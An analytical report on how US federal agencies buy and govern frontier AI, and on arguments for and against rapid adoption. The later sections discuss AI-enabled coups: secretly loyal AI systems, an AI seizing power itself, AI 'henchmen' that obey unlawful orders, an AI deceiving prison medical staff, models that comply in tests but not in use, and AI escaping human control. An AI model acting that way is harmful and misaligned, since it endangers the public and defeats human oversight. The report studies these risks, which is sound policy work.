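# How the United States Government Uses Advanced AI in War and Public Administration, and What May Follow

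## How federal agencies obtain and govern AI

The United States federal government uses artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from sorting veterans' survey answers to helping choose targets in war. In 2017 the military began Project Maven, which used software to find objects in drone video, and in 2020 the first Trump administration ordered agencies to list their uses of AI. Since 2025, agencies have also been buying access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Private companies build these models and sell most of them to the public as well. The best known in government are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. One such model can summarise a contract, write software or draft a plan, so an agency can use a single purchase for many kinds of work.

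The Defense Department is by far the largest federal buyer of AI. The executive branch has called it the Department of War since September 2025, but only Congress can change the legal name, and official documents use both names.

### From contract to desk

A model reaches a government employee through a contract, then a security authorisation, then installation on a particular network. The contract is often the slow part. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that a contract under these rules can take two years to award. GAO reported this in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 purchases at four agencies.

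Agencies have found quicker ways to buy AI. They can order from a catalogue of approved vendors and prices maintained by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer. In August 2025 GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that any agency could use. The Defense Department can also sign "other transaction agreements", which Congress authorised for research, prototypes and follow-on production and which are exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. It signed four of these with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Cameron Stanley, who runs the department's central AI office, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office had cut the time for awarding such agreements from years to as little as 45 days, though he was assessing his own office's performance.

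Agencies sometimes acquire AI without ordering it. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

GAO auditors found that buying AI quickly had caused problems in some purchases. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that they could not require the vendor to test its disaster-planning tool after the award. Another team at the agency could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners because it had not secured certain data rights at the start. The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common such problems are. None of the four agencies was systematically recording these lessons for future purchases.

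Under the White House's purchasing guidance, an agency that has signed a contract for a model cannot use it until an official grants an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that the system may run. The Defense Department also assigns cloud services an "impact level" based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok that the department's staff use have cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information.

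Classified work uses separate networks, chiefly SIPR for secret and JWICS for top secret material, and the department admits vendors to these separately. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. Before that, the department had authorised only one frontier AI vendor for its most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

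Employees may use a model through a chat window, set up an "agent" (a model configured to carry out a recurring task with some independence), or use a model built into another company's program. For example, military staff at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the department's main AI-enabled command software.

### What a president can change alone

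Several kinds of rule govern all this, and they differ in how easily a president can undo them.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Can the president change it alone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | No | Yearly appropriations; the Defense Department's name |
| Regulation | Agencies, using powers from statutes | Not directly; agencies must go through formal rulemaking | Federal Acquisition Regulation |
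| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president | Yes | NSPM-11 |
| Budget office memorandum | Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff | Yes, through its director | M-25-21 |
| Department policy | The secretary | Yes, through the secretary | The Defense Department's AI strategy |

Most of the rules specific to AI are in the lower half of the table, and they have already been revised once. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, notes that this did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. That April the budget office replaced its own Biden-era memoranda but kept much of their content, including chief AI officers and yearly inventories of AI uses. A statute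 also requires the inventories for certain agencies, so a president could not simply abolish them.

Regulation and presidential instruction are less distinct in practice than they appear in the table. Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation in April 2025. The council in charge of the regulation issued new text as guidance and expected agencies to apply it before the formal rulemaking that would amend the regulation.

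### The rules now in force

Civilian agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. According to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-21 Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, set up a governance board, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. A use counts as high-impact when its output is "the principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences. For those uses, the agency must report on testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring and ways to appeal, although lawyers writing in the National Law Review noted that agencies may grant waivers. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. When the White House (2025) announced both memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer justified them by saying that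 agencies were falling behind on AI, largely because of needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

Under Biden, agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The current high-impact test is narrower and covers systems whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision. A program that ranks cases for human review could well influence the outcome without being the principal basis for it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had kept the label on 85% of those that carried it before. They removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department and a system that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies cited the "principal basis" wording for over half of the removals.

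The Defense Department has pushed further for speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on January 9, 2026, telling senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", such as the department's own rules on testing, certification, contracting or hiring, but not requirements set by law. He also told the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to office software, were to give first demonstrations within six months. The strategy also introduced the "any lawful use" term in AI contracts, over which the department and Anthropic fell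 out.

The case for the 30-day rule is that models improve so quickly that a soldier with last year's version is at a disadvantage against rivals and even the public. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry accept much of this and think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the rule leaves less time for testing. A general-purpose model needs more testing than older military software did because it does many tasks and changes constantly. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators may accept its output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Or they may see it fail and stop using it, in which case deploying it quickly will have achieved little. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match the increase from one vendor to eight.

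President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on June 5, 2026, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), has four "pillars". Under "adoption", agencies are to find missions where AI helps, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they are to prefer commercial or open-source models from several suppliers, and use custom systems where security or the mission requires them. "Assurance" covers testing, reliability and clauses that stop a vendor from disabling or altering a system the military depends on. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

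Most of the memorandum's practical content is in its deadlines. By September 3, 2026, 90 days after signature, officials were to produce:

- a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, to which M-25-21 does not apply
- a classified annex
- a plan for computing capacity, including a range for testing AI

By October 3, the 120-day deadline, the defence and intelligence agencies were to have updated their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. The same deadline applied to shared exchanges of data and models, a training curriculum, first steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts, a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard testing methods. White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before any publication.

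Experts disagree more about whether officials will carry out the memorandum than about its text. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate, and is using contracts and its own testing to regain some control. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law, since it leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use. In the same paper, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues that NSPM-11 has more in common with the Biden memorandum it replaced than the White House admits. He doubts whether an administration that resists checks on its power will hold itself accountable.

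NSPM-11 assigns the writing of test methods to the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and to the director of national intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it is therefore only partly fair. They have a point about money, since the test range and the research on reliability both depend on funds that Congress may or may not provide. The 30-day rule they attribute to NSPM-11 comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum's public text contains no such number.

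### Spending and the number of uses

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for Brookings by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), puts the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, or 98.9% of the total for all agencies. This is the combined value of contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and mentioned AI in their descriptions, not a yearly budget.

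"Potential value" is the contract ceiling, the most the government could pay if it ordered everything the contract allows. An agency that does not yet know how much it will need can sign a contract with a high ceiling and commit money only when it places orders. Such contracts make up most of the potential value in the study. Across all agencies, the ceilings totaled $91.8 billion, while the amount obligated, meaning legally committed, was $7.2 billion, or about 8 percent of that total.

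Even by the smaller figure, obligations grew steeply, since agencies had obligated $675 million in the study's previous batch, which covered about 20 months rather than 30. The Defense Department also appears to dominate, though less completely than the headline suggests, with 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, or about three quarters. A search for the words "artificial intelligence" will miss some contracts that involve AI and include others where AI is a small part of the work.

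The inventories are a better guide to civilian use than spending is, because a chatbot licence costs little next to a weapons programme. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times the number in 2023, according to Brookings. Five large agencies accounted for over half, while the 11 smallest reported 60 between them. Nearly 60% of uses with a known status were pilots or had not yet started. The Social Security Administration uses AI mostly to deliver services and process benefits. Just over half of the Justice Department's uses, 170 of them, support law enforcement.

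Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that the system's output decides something important. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the risk information that the budget office requires. Outsiders cannot tell from a missing entry whether the agency skipped the test or the appeal process, or just failed to report it. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, with varying care, and the inventories omit AI brought in by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team of 2025. The Defense Department keeps a separate tally and told GAO of 378 uses as of February 2026.

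### GenAI.mil

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a web portal through which the Defense Department offers commercial models to its roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. The department had also meant to add Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

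ChatGPT's rollout suggests that practice is far from the 30-day target. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9, but staff could not log in until more than six months later. The comparison is imperfect because bringing a new vendor onto a secure network takes more work than updating a model already there.

Officials have given many user counts for GenAI.mil. The most formal, in Stanley's written testimony of May 14, 2026, was over 1.2 million. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gave 1.5 million in June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave almost 1.7 million at the start of July. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, still said 1.7 million people had used the portal, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half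 a million ‘power users’*. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported another senior official's count of more than 2 million users in a single week. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so the two officials were presumably counting different things, or one of them had an old number.

Mazol also estimated that about 500,000 people use generative AI nearly every day, which is probably the more useful figure. He put the department's users at the start of Trump's second term at roughly 80,000. Training has lagged well behind. By Stanley's figures, the department had trained a little over 30,000 people by May, about one for every 40 users.

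Most of the known tasks are office work. Staff use the portal to draft and summarise documents, plan logistics and fill in travel forms. By May they had also deployed more than 60,000 agents, some of which search federal statutes for legislative requirements or answer questions about the law of armed conflict. As that last use shows, administrative work can be closely related to decisions about force. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks. Stanley, speaking at the same conference, worried about a shortage of computing capacity and wanted staff to use models no larger than the job requires.

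It is much harder to establish whether any of this improves the work. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said in April 2026 that he had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report that Congress requires. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, the team called the result its best report in five years a week later. Glassman did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work. Reporting has become a larger burden, as the number of reports that Congress demands from the department grew from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 by 2020. But Congress relies on these reports to supervise the department, and a well-written draft with a wrong figure would serve that purpose badly.

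The user counts measure logins, not time saved or errors made. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure both usage and "mission impact", and to base future funding mainly on the results. Because usage is much easier to measure, user counts may get too much weight in funding decisions.

### Oversight inside the Defense Department

The department's programme for "responsible AI", its name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, predates the current push and is led by a division of its central AI office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on October 14, 2026, found that the programme was short of staff and coordination. Citing the audit, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's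 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. The council meant to coordinate the work across the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The council stopped meeting under Biden, more than a year before the January 2026 strategy, so Hegseth's drive for speed does not fully explain the weakened safeguards. Officials blamed the lapse on competing work, including guidance on generative AI. The strategy does affect what happens next. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the staffing gap. Yet its officials told the auditors that the AI office was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its current restructuring, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

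GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, Bot Mutiny reported. But four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's output continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The findings on these ten uses cannot be generalized to the rest of the 378.

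The department has also been slow to show results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and had not said where they stood. Their piece is a commentary, not an audit, and its description fits some projects better than others. GenAI.mil, one of the seven, had over a million users by May. For projects such as the drone swarms or the agents for battle planning, a demonstration would have been the first public evidence that they work.

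Since then the public has had less information. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles, and the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new term marks no technical advance and does not change existing regulations unless Congress acts (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office's website was then redesigned, and by late November its leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System.

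## Arguments that government adoption will help or harm

The Defense Department's drive for speed and its thin oversight both bear on the older question of whether a government should adopt advanced AI quickly at all. Most of the arguments date from 2025, before the military push, and several concern AI systems that act far more independently than the office tools on GenAI.mil.

### Falling behind the private sector

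Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes a case for starting early and adopting steadily. Her argument, which the research organisation Forethought published, runs roughly as follows:

1. The federal government adopts AI more slowly than the private sector, and the gap will probably widen.
2. Advanced AI will create dangers that are technically complex and arrive quickly, including AI systems that escape human control.
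3. A government without comparable tools and expertise cannot understand those dangers in time, or check what AI companies tell it.
4. Training staff and updating systems takes a long time, so the government cannot wait for the dangers to appear.

On this argument, the government should begin now. For example, Vaintrob imagines the standards agency NIST testing new models quickly and the export control bureau monitoring compliance automatically.

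She supports the first premise with job advertisements, which were four times as likely to involve AI in the private sector as in the public sector, and with surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Job advertisements are a rough proxy for AI use, since an agency can buy a chatbot without hiring a specialist. Her account of the causes is more persuasive. Agencies are short of technical staff, their computer systems are old, their data is scattered, and officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. These problems are long-standing, so she expects them to persist.

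Vaintrob adds that a fixed delay produces a growing gap in capability if AI improves faster than linearly. Suppose that the capability of the best models doubles every d months, and that the government uses models L months behind the best. The delay then spans L/d doublings, so the best models are 2^(L/d) times as capable as the government's. With a delay of 12 months and a doubling time of 6, the ratio is 4. If the doubling time falls to 4 months, the same delay gives a ratio of 8, and the government would have to cut its delay to 8 months to bring the ratio back to 4.

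While d and L stay constant, the ratio does too, and Vaintrob's claim is correct only in the sense that the absolute difference grows. The ratio grows only if progress speeds up or the government falls further behind. These doubling times are assumptions because capability has no agreed unit, and a model that is four times as capable by some measure will not make an office four times as good at its work.

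The formula is still useful for judging the Defense Department's 30-day target. If capability doubles every six months, the best models will be about 12% more capable than the department's after a one-month delay, and twice as capable after a six-month delay. But the department counts its 30 days from public release, and AI companies can use their own models before then. Vaintrob lists this early access among the companies' lasting advantages. The government is therefore further behind the companies it is supposed to oversee than the target implies.

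Vaintrob's paper came out on April 1, 2025, two days before the budget office issued M-25-21 and eight months before GenAI.mil opened. She named three developments that could keep the gap from widening: adoption becoming a top national priority, a plateau in AI progress, or the government taking more direct control of AI development. The first has arguably happened in the military. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the Trump administration, describes Pentagon adoption as accelerating. But Brookings found that use across the whole government remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The premise that adoption is slow is therefore weakest for the military and still plausible for many civilian agencies, which Vaintrob paid more attention to.

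Vaintrob warns that if adoption is uneven and most agencies have little AI expertise, a part of the government that does have it may take on more and more responsibility simply because it can handle more. Discussing the paper later, she gave the Defense Department as a possible example.

### Dependence on AI companies

Vaintrob posted *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers debated it with her. Michael Dickens, the most critical of them, doubted that adoption would improve oversight. He argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict its development because doing so would hurt them. He compared AI to Microsoft Office. Vaintrob had already suggested that Microsoft's position in government gives it undue advantages, and Dickens saw no reason AI companies could not gain the same position.

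Vaintrob shared the worry but expected companies to have much more influence over a government that had no expertise of its own or bought from only one supplier. She thought that without AI, public oversight would be ineffective or would fall to private actors. Another commenter pointed out that the government uses a lot of software without doing much to promote software development, and that regular users ought to understand a product's faults. Dickens replied that if Office turned out to be dangerous, its place in government procedures would surely make a ban less likely.

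Distinguishing dependence on one company from dependence on the whole industry resolves part of this disagreement. The Defense Department's move from one vendor to eight on its classified networks should make it easier to drop any one of them. It would not help officials who wanted to slow all eight, for instance by limiting how capable new models may be, which is the kind of restriction Dickens was worried about.

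Dickens also argued, against Vaintrob, that governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling, not because they are incompetent. He considered SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, competent enough. Vaintrob answered that regulation needs both willingness and competence, since a law requiring companies to test their models achieves little if officials cannot tell whether the companies have complied. Another commenter added that many people oppose AI regulation because they expect the government to botch it, though a third thought that raising competence across the whole government would be a very roundabout way to win their trust.

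Dickens's objection limits the lag argument but does not refute it. Better tools may be necessary for good oversight, but they will not produce it under leaders who do not want it. Dickens also complained that government purchases add to AI companies' revenue and so speed up AI development. Vaintrob thought this effect was small because private customers and investors dominate the market.

### Late adoption and haste

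Vaintrob's other main reason for starting early is that a government that delays may end up adopting AI in a rush. She expects pressure to automate to keep building until there is a shock, such as a foreign hack that embarrasses the administration or a terrorist attack that an agency was too slow to prevent. Agencies would then cut corners on testing and security. They would also be buying more capable systems, which are more dangerous to deploy untested, and probably from fewer companies with more bargaining power. Gradual adoption would let agencies build expertise and safeguards before that point.

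Dickens found this plausible but noted that the paper offered no evidence for it. Vaintrob replied that she was more confident of this point than of most others, but did not argue it further. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a disaster-planning tool under a deadline and could not make the vendor test it. This is some evidence for the claim about haste, but it does not show that agencies that start early have fewer failures.

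Hegseth's January 2026 military AI strategy suggests that officials can rush adoption as a matter of policy, even without a crisis. Starting early is safer only if agencies use the extra time for testing, and a 30-day rule leaves them little time to test. Vaintrob herself feared that even steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or lead them to want more automation than the government can safely handle.

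She does not treat speed as good in itself. She says people who control a government AI system could build in behaviour that later officials would find very hard to change, or use the system to reach sensitive data. Agencies might also sacrifice reliability for efficiency where reliability is essential. She recommends looking first for measures that improve both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff, approving vetted products faster and giving agencies the capacity to test models themselves. She also wants qualified people ready to take over if an automated system fails.

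In case the government rushes anyway, she proposes "standby" teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. These teams would save time finding expertise but would do little to speed up approvals, contracts and staff training, which cause much of the delay.

### Military advantage and arms races

The military has a separate reason to adopt AI quickly. Rivals can build or obtain models of similar quality, so owning one gives no lasting advantage. The advantage goes to the force that adopts the technology most widely, training its people and changing its procedures so that ordinary units use it well. A force that adopts slowly would fall behind even if its country had invented the best models. On this reasoning, training matters more than the number of accounts, but the Defense Department has expanded accounts much faster than training.

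Vaintrob warns, however, that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, which could start an increasingly reckless race. Suppose the United States and a rival have equally effective forces, and that adopting AI makes a force 50% more effective but brings some risk of a serious accident. If only the United States adopts AI, it gains an advantage. Once its rival does the same, the forces are equal again and both countries carry the risk. Each would still prefer adopting AI to being the only one without it, so neither has a reason to stop alone.

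The disagreement is about whether the rival's pace depends on America's. Legal scholars who otherwise want strict limits on government AI doubt that it does. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that if the federal government hesitates, foreign competitors might not, and Washington might then feel it had little choice but to follow. In that case, American restraint would give up an advantage without preventing anything.

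But even a rival that would adopt AI in any case may do so less carefully if it thinks it is far behind, because fear of losing could lead it to skip tests it would otherwise have run. That version of the arms race argument is a reason to keep safeguards and let rivals see them, and it leaves open how fast to adopt AI. It also applies more strongly to drone swarms than to software that fills in travel forms, which gives a rival little reason to respond. Vaintrob accordingly advises against focusing too heavily on military AI, but the known federal contracts are overwhelmingly military.

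### Officials who can refuse

Adoption could also change who holds power within the United States. A president who wanted to rule unlawfully would need soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out orders. Those people can refuse, stall, resign or tell the press. O'Keefe and colleagues call this reliance on an imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny. They include workers outside government, whose resistance could make a coup economically costly. If AI systems did enough of the work and obeyed whoever commanded them, a leader could do without many of the people who might refuse.

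*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders might openly make AI systems loyal to themselves. Someone with access to the systems' development might give them secret loyalties. Or a few people might get exclusive use of capabilities that nobody else could match. A company's executives or engineers could create secret loyalties without a president's involvement.

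The fewer people an unlawful plan needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose it. Suppose a plan needs 100 participants, each has an independent 2% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about 82%. Real refusals are not independent, because one person's refusal can encourage others and fear can keep a whole office quiet, but this rough example shows that AI could weaken the safeguard considerably without replacing everyone.

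One reason to keep people involved in decisions to use force is the hope that they would refuse or report an illegal order. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The same safeguard also applies to abuses much smaller than a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will suffer permanent eye damage without a daily medicine. The warden, angry at a sign of disrespect, forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff would not be liable, because the AI deceived them. If the state's law also shielded it from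 suits, the prisoner would have no one to sue.

One counterargument is that the systems critics fear are not the ones in use. Most known uses of GenAI.mil are office tasks, and O'Keefe and colleagues say their main concern is future agents as competent as human experts at any computer-based work, a standard the agents of 2025 did not meet. Human refusal is also an inconsistent safeguard, since officials often carry out orders that courts later find unlawful. And AI could strengthen some checks on the executive. Vaintrob suggests systems that detect waste or corruption and report it to congressional committees. That would depend on who controlled the systems, and the executive branch controls nearly all of those described so far.

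In a forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that a hostile AI system could take power for itself during an attempted coup, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone else, even if the coup fails.

### AI designed to obey the law

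O'Keefe and colleagues propose building part of the lost safeguard into the AI itself. A "law-following" AI would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones, but would otherwise be loyal to the people it works for. Their paper calls an agent without this constraint an "AI henchman". O'Keefe and colleagues would start with core constitutional and criminal law, because requiring an AI to obey every law may be too burdensome.

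Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because frontier models can read statutes and court decisions directly and reason about them with some reliability. Their proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a parallel in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality.

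They give deterrence as the reason for starting with government. An official who breaks the law may fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, although various immunities weaken the threat. None of these deters an AI agent, and an agent that is merely loyal has no reason to obey the law except to keep its superiors out of trouble. The government therefore has to rely more on prevention than on punishment after the fact. They suggest that agencies test agents before deploying them in sensitive roles and reject any that score below a minimum. Courts could also set aside official directives that came from a lawless agent.

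*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the more than forty scholars who took part disputed this premise about deterrence. The report leaves open how such a system should interpret the law and how strictly it should obey.

#### Who interprets the law

An AI agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which would tie it to an existing human authority. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The agent also should not treat an act as lawful just because it expects to hide the evidence or obtain a presidential pardon.

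The president's authority makes the problem harder. Presidents can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If AI agents must accept those interpretations, they provide no check on a president whose lawyers will approve anything. If they may reject them, Congress would have given software a veto over the president's reading of the law, which may violate the Constitution. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

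Judges could also gain too much power. If one district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, a single mistake would have enormous effects. The paper suggests sending such disputes first to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

A narrower rule, under which agents refuse only clearly unlawful orders, would avoid many of these disputes. An order to fabricate a medical note, for example, is clearly unlawful under almost any theory of interpretation. But a leader with competent lawyers would try to make an unlawful order look debatable, so the rule would protect least against orders with a carefully prepared legal pretext.

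#### Emergencies

When an AI agent doubts that an order is lawful, it could consult a human lawyer. During an attack there may be no time for that, and the agent must then either obey or refuse. Refusing a lawful order could lead to deaths. But if agents obey whenever there is no time to check, anyone planning an abuse would have a reason to declare an emergency first.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect perfect obedience to every law, and the workshop participants discussed the drawbacks of automatic compliance even in ordinary times. People often resent perfect enforcement of rules they support, such as traffic laws, because legislators wrote many rules assuming that officials would apply them with discretion. Legislators could say in advance which prohibitions hold in every emergency and which allow exceptions, but they would have to do so for situations they cannot foresee.

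#### A veto for the maker

Private companies build frontier models, so a company that designs its model to refuse certain tasks could gain a say over government policy. The Wire's opinion article *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* objects that corporate safety teams are making consequential choices about modern warfare without a democratic mandate or judicial review. The refusals would not always favour the same party. An essay on the legal website Lawfare asks whether a future president should be able to stop doing business with xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

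Supporters of law-following AI reply, fairly convincingly, that Congress and the courts would set the limits instead of the company. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints than a company's moral principles and has established ways of settling disputes. This only partly answers the objection, because a company would still train the model and so influence how it interprets the law, unless the government could test this independently. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department raises a related question, but it concerns contract terms that bind the customer rather than refusals trained into the model.

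#### Reliability and delay

All of this assumes that developers can make models obey the law reliably. The workshop report concedes that developers do not yet know how to make AI systems reliably do what their users intend, and making them obey the law is unlikely to be easier. A model might also refuse unlawful orders during a test but follow them in use. Testing also takes time, and O'Keefe and colleagues call delay perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that designers can find requirements that still allow rapid adoption, but admit that this work remains to be done.

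They are also sceptical of the simpler alternative, banning government use of AI agents. Agents could improve public services, and officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones whose behaviour people can no longer evaluate without help.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Each argument so far emphasises what the models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give more weight to the organisations that use them. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in this sense.

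They reject technological determinism, the view that superintelligent AI will remove such obstacles, which they attribute to many AI chief executives. They also reject the opposite tendency to treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, they argue that faster drug discovery will not produce faster cures if clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials quicker without making them unsafe.

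This view changes the meaning of the lag formula. Suppose an agency can benefit from a model only as far as its staff, data and procedures allow. If the best model has a capability of 8 on some scale but the agency can use only 2, replacing a model of capability 4 with the best one gains nothing. The agency would do better to train its staff or repair its data. Vaintrob would probably agree with much of this, because most of the causes of delay on her list are institutional. She differs in thinking that AI may create dangers faster than institutions can adjust.

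As evidence, Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. Much government work is also open-ended, since there is no answer key for deciding whether a threat is serious or a regulation is worth its cost.

A determinist would reply that AI can do the institutional work too, by drafting the contracts, cleaning the data and training the staff. A more immediate difficulty is that leaders can choose to remove procedures. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, for example, can waive the department's own rules, so an institution's pace is partly a political choice. Some of the procedures that slow adoption also catch errors or let an official object, so removing them can speed up both the benefits and the harms.

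### Evidence for and against

Most of these arguments are forecasts, but they imply different outcomes as agencies adopt AI. Coups are so rare that we can learn little from the absence of one. The table's entry for concentrated power therefore covers the conditions that would make a coup easier.

| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption weakens oversight | Willing officials cannot check AI companies' claims because they lack tools or expertise | Well-equipped agencies oversee companies no better than poorly equipped ones |
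| Dependence weakens independence | Agencies soften rules for suppliers that they cannot replace | Agencies restrict or replace a major supplier without serious disruption |
| Late adopters rush | Slow agencies buy untested systems after a crisis and suffer more failures than early adopters | Early adopters fail as often, or rush without a crisis |
| Wide absorption brings military advantage | Trained units clearly outperform untrained units that have the same models | Access to a better model matters more than training |
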